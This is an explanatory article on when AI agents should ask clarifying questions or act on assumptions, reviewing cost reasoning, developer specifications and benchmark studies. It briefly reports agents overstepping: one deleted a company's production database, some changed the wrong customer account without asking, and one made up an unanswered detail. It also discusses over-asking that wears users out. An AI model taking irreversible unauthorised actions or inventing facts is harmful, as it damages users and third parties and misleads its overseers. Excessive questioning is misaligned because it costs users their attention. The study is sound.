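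Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tested in October 2026, opened the second record whenever the match count included one, and never acted after opening it. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in at least 93% of runs.

Zhao and colleagues show that if nothing the agent can read reveals whether one record matches or two, it will act without asking equally often in both cases, so that last result isn't really a failure of judgement. Making the agent more cautious can only make it ask more in both. They found a similar trade-off when they added an instruction to do only what the user's words authorised. The agents then acted on one of two counted matches in 9% of runs, down from 54%, but they also became less willing to act when there was only one match and nothing to worry about.

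An agent is often in the same position with preferences. The manager's calendar and email may look the same whether or not anyone on the team is vegetarian. The agent can then estimate p only from what is typical of other people, and searching longer won't improve the estimate.

Zhao and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't use probabilities. An agent may act only if, for each claim the action depends on, it has verified the claim, the user has settled it, or the agent has disclosed it while the action can still be undone. They developed this standard for factual claims, such as that there is only one reservation under a given name. If it also covered preferences, an agent that was 99% sure what the user wanted would still have to ask or disclose its assumption. That seems right when paying a non-refundable deposit but excessive when choosing between a 7:00 and a 7:15 pm reservation.

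### Several gaps at once

An agent that considers each gap separately can make the wrong choice even if all its estimates are right. In the earlier example, the agent faces five gaps and has an independent 80% chance of guessing each one correctly. If the manager has a 90% chance of noticing a problem in time, each gap taken alone has an expected cost of $4.90. A question costs $6, so the agent never asks.

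But the chance of at least one wrong guess is 67%. If any wrong guess means the same repair or the same $200 loss, the expected cost of the whole booking is

0.67 × $24.50 ≈ $16.50

Asking the manager five separate questions would cost $30, so guessing is still better. One message covering all five points might cost $10, which is better than both. The agent can find this option only if it adds up the risks for the whole task before it starts booking.

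### Losses that fall on other people

Ji and colleagues note that when an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, it also disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the database. At the dinner, the manager may lose $200, but the vegetarians also go hungry. An agent that counts only its user's losses will take too many risks that could harm other people.

Including other people in L partly corrects this. But the people who bear the loss usually don't see the agent's plan, so they can't object in time. Asking the user doesn't help either when the user has no right to agree, as in the gym case.

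For the same reason, an agent can't treat the calculation as permission to act. If the manager hasn't authorised a payment, the agent may not make it, even when the expected loss is low. The calculation is useful for choosing among actions the agent may already take, which include most choices about cuisine, time and noise.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* shows that the first draft, from May 2024, included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among its default behaviours. By February 2025 the default also covered stating assumptions, and thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this default as a guideline. Guidelines are the weakest of the document's five levels of authority, and context alone can override them.

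In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added principles for agents that act in the world. These have root authority, the highest level, so neither users nor developers can switch them off. The October 2025 text from OpenAI (2025) lines up with the cost calculation fairly well:

| Part of the decision | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|
| How likely the guess is to be right | Assume that users want what "an average, reasonable human being" would want, and take account of context and history |
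| What a question costs | Avoid trivial questions and settle the most consequential uncertainties |
| Whether anyone notices an error in time | State assumptions and communicate side effects |
| How large the final loss is | Minimise "expected irreversible costs" and prefer steps that are easy to reverse |
| Whether the agent has permission | Stay within the agreed scope, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest |

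OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mentioned no change to the principles for agents in its summaries of those updates.

The advice about the average person is sensible for one user's minor preferences, but it works less well for a group, as the earlier calculation for a party of eight showed. An agent that follows it should ask more readily when acting for several people. OpenAI allows for this, since it wants the model to be cautious in agentic work when the user's goals or values are unclear.

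Before a long task, the user and the agent should agree on the scope of the agent's autonomy: which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including how much time and money it may spend), and when it must stop and ask. A product can set this scope in advance, or the agent can propose it. OpenAI suggests recording it in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope.

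OpenAI illustrates this with a user who wants a business trip to London and tells the assistant to "go ahead and book everything". In the recommended answer, before booking anything, the assistant lists the dates, a hotel near Canary Wharf and the airport transfers, says it will assume non-stop flights, proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, and asks for corrections. The user had mentioned neither a budget nor a preference for non-stop flights, so this message lets them correct both assumptions and give permission before the assistant spends any money.

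This is stricter than a literal reading of "go ahead", but the calculation supports it, because the losses from a wrong set of flights would be large compared with the time it takes to read six lines. Like any list the agent writes, though, the preview can show only the assumptions the agent has noticed.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. An agent that read the dinner request too literally might accept any free table on Thursday, while one that read it too liberally might move the dinner to Friday because a better restaurant had space. This is good advice for guessing what the user wants, but it isn't enough by itself to determine when the agent should ask about its remaining doubts.

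All of these are statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Its published compliance tests cover text-only interactions, and for now it measures agentic behaviour internally. Outsiders therefore can't use the published tests to check whether OpenAI's agents state their assumptions before they spend money.

### Would more questions wear people out?

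Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Ji and colleagues say that Anthropic presents its "auto mode" as a response to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts they nearly always accept. If a developer adds more prompts to prevent wrong guesses, users may read each one less carefully.

Asking more often could let more harmful actions through. Suppose an agent is about to take five harmful actions in a week, and each one triggers a prompt. A user who gets 20 prompts that week and reads 90% of them will catch four or five of the harmful actions. A user who gets 200 and reads 30% will catch one or two. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how each question takes time to answer and also makes the user less likely to notice the next problem.

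The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users approve actions out of habit. Perhaps most of the actions were fine and users read the prompts before agreeing, in which case the remaining 7% could include some very useful refusals. To find out, someone would have to insert actions that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve.

Permission prompts are also easier to answer without thinking than clarifying questions. A user can click "yes" to "Allow payment?" by reflex, but has to think at least briefly about the guests to answer "Does anyone have dietary needs?" The approval rate is therefore weaker evidence against good clarifying questions than against more permission prompts. Still, both draw on the same user's attention, and OpenAI similarly warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything.

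An agent can best answer the objection by asking fewer, better-chosen questions. It should look up whatever it can first, then ask about the gaps where a wrong guess has the highest expected harm. Questions about the deposit and the diets would rank well above one about the exact hour.

How the agent asks also matters. Zhao and colleagues modified tau-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated retail customers, by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup tool returned that other customer first, the earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then tried a lookup that required the customer's street and returned an account only if it matched. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as they had with only one such customer, provided the user knew the street and answered truthfully.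 Asking "Which street do you live on?" works because the two customers would answer differently, while "Is this your account?" would be more likely to get a quick yes.

Grouping questions reduces interruptions, as the five gaps showed, but a user may answer only part of a long message. In Xie and colleagues' coding example, the agent asked about three things at once, got no answer about one and made up the missing answer. The agent has to check which questions are still unanswered before it continues.

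An agent can preview its plan instead of asking for a series of separate approvals. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT can show a plan when it starts work, so that the user can redirect it before it finishes. This suits a user who is watching, but if the user is a manager who has gone into a meeting, the agent needs to wait, at least before it does anything final.

Reversible first steps make that wait less disruptive. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to archive the emails instead and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. The user gets most of the benefit straight away and can easily restore an email that was archived by mistake.

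Good timing can also make a question less disruptive. Horvitz found that people spent longer on longer emails before opening the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those emails. If the user didn't answer, it displayed an apology and disappeared. An agent also needs a safe default for when the user doesn't reply. For the dinner, it could hold the table without paying and send the manager one message: "I can hold a 7 pm steakhouse table for eight until 5 pm. Does anyone have dietary needs, and may I pay a non-refundable $200 deposit?" If the manager doesn't reply by then, the team loses the table without having spent the $200.

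## How much does asking help, and can it be trained?

When a request leaves something out, an agent that can ask questions usually recovers part of the lost performance, and occasionally all of it. To measure this, researchers take a task that agents can already do, delete part of the instructions, and let the agent ask a simulated user for the missing part. Training and better prompts can both improve the questions. The simulated user nearly always knows the answer, but a real user, such as the manager planning a dinner, might not.

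### Deleting details from tasks that agents can do

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this kind from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use a range of online tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real bugs to fix. It keeps only tasks that leading models could complete or, for the office work, get about halfway through, so that a failure after a deletion is more likely to come from the deletion than from the difficulty of the task.

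A language model picked out the pieces of each instruction that could be deleted and sorted them into four dimensions:

- the goal, such as what kind of summary to write
- constraints, such as the budget for a flight
- inputs, such as which dataset to use
- context, such as which people "the team" refers to

The model also estimated how much damage each deletion would do and how easily an agent could guess the missing piece. It then wrote variants of the task with one or two pieces missing, and agents attempted each variant three times. Pu and colleagues called a variant critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the outcomes varied, and benign if the agent reliably succeeded. They dropped variants that had become a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes a request for all users if the age range is removed.

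The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are critical, 94 divergent and 70 harmless. Pu and colleagues chose these proportions, so the average scores don't measure how often a missing detail ruins a task in ordinary work.

GPT-4.1 played the user. It had the original instruction and answered questions only about the deleted parts. The agents' prompt warned them that information might be missing, so they probably asked more often than they would have without the warning. These are some of the results, counting a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

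| Benchmark | Model | Original tasks | Details deleted, no questions | Details deleted, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
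| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

Someone who runs the agent once would see lower scores, because these give it three chances.

On MCP-Atlas, being able to ask questions let Opus 4.5 recover 31 of the 53 points it had lost. About 28 of those 31 came from the critical variants, where its score rose from 14% to 70%. Asking added little on the harmless variants, and GPT-5.2 passed slightly fewer of them when it could ask (17 of 20, down from 19).

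Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, but it asked in only 11% of runs there. It also had less need to ask, since it solved 45% of the critical variants without help.

GPT-5.2's recovery on SWE-Bench Pro may be partly luck. Without asking questions, it passed 0% of the critical variants and 100% of the others, which suggests that Pu and colleagues used its own runs to sort them. If so, some variants counted as critical only because GPT-5.2 happened to fail all three attempts, and it would have passed a few of those on another try without asking. Its final score of 91% also isn't strictly comparable with its 88% on the original tasks, because some of those tasks appear in several variants.

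### More questions, smaller gains

GPT-5.2 asked in the largest share of runs on all three benchmarks. It gained the least per question on MCP-Atlas, where Sonnet 4.5 made the same 32-point gain with fewer than half as many questions. It also tied with Sonnet 4.5 for the smallest gain per question on TheAgentCompany. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the other models rarely asked, it gained the most.

An agent deciding whether to interrupt somebody needs to know what the *next* question is worth, which an average can't tell it. Another of Pu and colleagues' experiments gives a rough idea. They told Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user and measured the gain in partial-credit scores on MCP-Atlas:

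| What the prompt said about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The returns seem to fall off steeply somewhere around 186 questions. The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, the next 62 about 0.11 each, and the last 80 only about 0.03 each. However, differences of a point or two could be noise, and the prompts may have changed which questions the agent asked as well as how many.

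With the busy user, Sonnet 4.5 therefore dropped even some questions that would have prevented a factual failure, which the prompt still allowed. It still prioritized sensibly, asking most often about critical variants and least often about harmless ones. If the manager writes "I'm in meetings all day, don't bother me", the agent may reasonably skip the question about the exact hour, but it might also skip the one about diets.

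Pu and colleagues used another model to look for faults in the questions. Among runs in which a model asked anything, it judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% and Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%. Across all models, they missed the important gap or asked about the wrong thing in 41% of these runs, and in 58% of those that failed. The judge also flagged nearly all of GPT-5.2's runs for poor question quality, mostly because GPT-5.2 put several questions into one message, although grouping them reduces interruptions.

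Telling GPT-5.2 to plan before acting didn't help much either. On the office tasks, it asked questions in 80% of runs, up from 73%. But the four prompting strategies Pu and colleagues tried all scored between 17% and 19% on the critical variants when questions were allowed.

Vague wording can do more harm than leaving a detail out. Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% of 233 office tasks when details were deleted from the instructions, but only 19.2% when the same details were replaced with vague wording. In one task, the original instruction specifies sky-blue header cells and includes the exact colour code. The deleted version is to change the colour, with no colour named, while the vague version specifies "a specific shade of blue". Pu and colleagues suggest that a deletion lets the agent see that something is missing, whereas a vague phrase leads it to guess confidently. That is plausible, but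 the comparison covers only one model and measured its failure rate, not whether it noticed the missing information. If the explanation is right, "book somewhere nice" might be riskier than "book a restaurant".

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

An agent can go wrong at three steps: noticing that information is missing, asking for it, and using the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these separately on 500 bug reports. GPT-4o shortened each report to a summary that left out most of the details, and also played a user who had the full report.

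Models were weakest at noticing that information was missing. The researchers gave each model a mix of full and shortened reports and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. Claude Sonnet 4, told only that it could ask if something was unclear, asked no questions for 44% of the shortened reports. When it was told that questions were critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and it asked questions for only 3% of the full reports.

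The same encouragement didn't work on other models. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about 93% of the full reports, so a question from it hardly indicated that anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three prompts, although it was one of the better models at programming in the group.

When the prompt required the models to ask questions, all six solved significantly more of the shortened reports, and the largest improvement was 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got on the full reports, while Llama reached 54% of its full-report score. Claude Sonnet 4 got about as much information from four questions as Qwen did from six, because it explored the code first and asked only for what it couldn't find there.

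An agent that gets an answer may not use it. Sometimes the user told Qwen which file to change, and Qwen searched for the file anyway. It succeeded slightly less often on reports where it had obtained file locations than on the rest.

These models are now old, and the summaries left out more detail than the vague reports people write, which more often include an error message or a snippet of code. An agent would probably gain less from asking about a typical real report than it did here.

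### Teaching a model which questions to ask

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) went on to train a model to ask better questions. They first needed to know which missing information matters and which questions a user can answer.

For the first part, they deleted different kinds of information from bug reports and had the same coding agent attempt 700 of the resulting versions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when nothing was missing. They then used Shapley values to measure each kind of information's average contribution across different combinations of the others. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure contributed most, followed by details of how to implement the fix. A description of the behaviour the user expected, which is the closest of these to a preference, contributed less. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is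 tentative.

They also claim that the details people omit most often aren't the ones that matter most. This is hard to assess because the paper gives conflicting frequencies. One table lists error information as missing from 65% of vague reports and expected behaviour from 33%, but the text swaps the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly omitted detail and the most important, which contradicts the claim.

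The researchers studied which questions users can answer by checking whether the full report contained the answer. Good questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as "Share the stack trace". Bad ones asked about the program's internals, such as the order in which its components run. In the dinner example, the manager can answer or pass along "Does anyone have dietary needs?" but not "What is your tolerance for ambient noise in decibels?"

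The reward combines these findings with two safeguards. Each part is a score from 0 to 1:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy falls when the report already answers a question. Diversity falls when the model repeats questions or asks stock ones that would fit any report. Answerability is the share of questions that the full report answers, and relevance gives more credit for the kinds of information that contributed most to success. The measures are scored in that order, and a set of questions that fails one earns nothing and is not scored on the rest. Otherwise the model could score well on answerability by asking for things the user had already said.

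The researchers trained CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters, which only asks the questions. A separate coding agent then did the work. These are the results on 250 vague bug reports:

| Who asked the questions | Reports solved | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

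CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three reports, so the two are effectively level, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. It recovered about three quarters of the performance lost to the missing details. Even after training, the full reports contained answers to only about 37% of its questions, about the same share as for GPT-5.

When the researchers removed answerability from the reward, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions mislead the coding agent, but the scores don't fully support this. GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable than those of the model trained without the answerability reward, and slightly less relevant, yet they helped the agent solve 29.6% of the reports. Something else must have made the other model's questions less useful.

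### Training the agent itself

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained an agent to ask the user questions as well as do the task. Their reward has three parts. The first gives the agent points for completing the task. The second scores its questions. The agent gets a bonus of 0.05 if all of them are easy for the user to answer, and loses 0.1 for each one the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do research. The third adds or subtracts points depending on whether the agent respects the user's preferences.

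These preferences concern the conversation, such as wanting no questions at all or wanting answers in a particular file format, rather than personal tastes, such as which food someone likes. The study therefore shows whether an agent can learn *how* somebody wants to be asked, which is a different skill from finding out what they want done.

The main task was to find which functions in a program needed changing, starting from a vague request. All scores are out of 100:

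| Training of the 36-billion-parameter model | Functions found | Interactions that were easy for the user | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Reward for task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

The agent trained on success alone did the task just as well but respected its user less. This is more direct evidence about training than the conjectures about human raters, because the researchers changed only the reward. But without the penalties for difficult questions, the agent asked more of them as training went on, so the result doesn't show that success-only training stops agents from asking.

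With all three rewards, the agent learned to ask in every vague coding task, up from half of them, and still rarely asked when the request was complete. The skill also carried over to fixing whole bugs, where its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests but fell from 56% to 53% on complete ones.

Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79%. They gave it an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained version and 3.79 for GPT-5. But the trained agent solved 71% of the problems, compared with 70% for the untrained version, so the questions seem to have made people happier with the agent without helping it solve many more problems.

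Participants also found more of the trained agent's questions demanding than the simulated user had. Such questions had been very rare in training, but in the study the trained agent asked more of them than the other two agents did. Some participants complained about generic questions, and about an agent that went round in circles when they didn't have the details it asked for.

### Better instructions without training

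Changing a model's prompt is cheaper than training the model. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* tests a method of changing the prompt called DisPO. A coding assistant read 600 conversations between GPT-5.4 and a simulated user, looked for recurring mistakes such as wrong assumptions and pointless questions, and used them to write a fixed set of instructions, with no change to GPT-5.4 itself.

These are the results on AmbigQA, the source of the ambiguous trivia questions that Su and Cardie used:

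| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Correct in the end | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Repeated questions per conversation | Conversations with no such faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 63.5% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 31.8% |
| Ask whenever something is ambiguous | 59.8% | 0.28 | 1.83 | 24.6% |
| DisPO | 64.7% | 0.68 | 0.15 | 39.5% |

Telling the agent to ask questions constantly cut wrong assumptions by about two thirds, but it also more than doubled the length of the conversations and lowered accuracy by almost four points. The same instruction also lowered accuracy on a database task and made little difference on a chart-drawing task. It isn't clear why accuracy fell. The agent often split one ambiguity into ever finer questions, and some conversations may have reached the ten-turn limit before it gave a right answer.

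DisPO avoided that problem, but the improvement was modest. GPT-5.4 still made a wrong assumption in many conversations, and its accuracy improved over no instructions by about as much as it varied between repeated runs. The researchers tested the finished prompt on the same benchmarks that the 600 conversations came from, so the prompt might do less well on unfamiliar tasks.

### When the user doesn't know yet

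*Beyond expert users* argues that agents should help people form preferences they don't yet have. It borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product features. People can easily form a view on some features, so the agent only needs to ask. They can judge a second kind only after seeing examples, and understand a third kind only after an explanation. The manager can state a price limit immediately, may need to see two dining rooms to choose between lively and quiet, and may need to hear what a minimum-spend clause is before deciding whether to accept one.

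A small study supports this. Researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, and every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. They may have felt some pressure to write something, so these figures don't show that the preferences were firm.

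CoShop, the benchmark built on this idea and published in June 2026, simulates shoppers who start with only a few preferences. A shopper learns of another only when the agent asks, shows or explains the right thing. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches a catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using only the preferences formed so far. The choice counts as correct if it is the item a real customer bought or rated highly.

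GPT-5.2 was the best agent on clothes, with 56% right, and GPT-4.1-mini was the best on films and books, with 46% and 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start but 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation, so search wasn't the main problem. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

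The agents typically asked six to ten questions but hardly ever explained anything. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions only asked the shopper to confirm something already said. The agents showed examples, but often described them in terms of features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1-mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%.

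The low scores are partly due to strict scoring. The clothing catalogue has 37,570 items, and an agent that picks a different grey sweater from the target fails even if the shopper would have been equally happy with it. Another model identified which features each question referred to, and it was right on only 74% of questions in a check, so some agents may have received no credit for good questions.

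### What simulated users leave untested

The simulated shoppers in CoShop don't know their preferences at first, but each ends up wanting the features of a preset item, whatever the agent shows them. A real manager choosing a restaurant might prefer a quiet one after seeing it beside a karaoke bar, but a lively one after seeing it beside an empty dining room. Since CoShop's shoppers also never change their minds, the benchmark can't show whether an agent helped someone form a preference or talked them into one.

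A fixed answer also limits which questions count as good. Suppose the hidden specification for the dinner covers the cuisine, the price and the hour, because its author never thought about diets. An agent that asks "Does anyone have dietary needs?" has asked the most useful question. In *LHAW*, the simulated user would tell it to use its best judgement. The question would count as irrelevant in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* and as unanswerable in CLARITI's training, and Sun and colleagues would deduct 0.1 points for it. Training against fixed answers like these could teach an agent not to look for gaps that the specification's author didn't foresee.

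These simulated users are also more cooperative than many real ones. In the DisPO tests, the user corrects every wrong assumption in the next message, so a bad guess adds only one turn.

Simulated users, like the script in Yang and Wang's engineering study, answer immediately and rarely make mistakes. No test here measures how much an interruption disrupts the user. *LHAW* used a sentence in the prompt to describe one user as "very busy", but that user answered as promptly as the others.

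As Xie and colleagues also found, results can depend on which model simulates the user. Sun and colleagues tested their trained agent with five models as the user, and the share of interactions that counted as easy ranged from 75% to 89%. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, replacing GPT-5 with the weaker Phi-4 as an ordinary simulated user lowered the agent's accuracy from 63% to 45%. With the paper's own simulator, which can reveal only preferences on a fixed list, accuracy was about 62% with either model. This restriction makes the results easier to reproduce, but it also makes the simulated user less like a person.

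Even the human participants in the study by Sun and colleagues worked on bugs from a benchmark rather than on something they wanted done themselves. They could see the full description and the correct fix on screen, so they had a fixed answer to work from, much like a simulated user. A more realistic experiment would let people delegate their own errands, allow the agent to ask questions on a random half of the errands, and count how many results people later had to change or undo.
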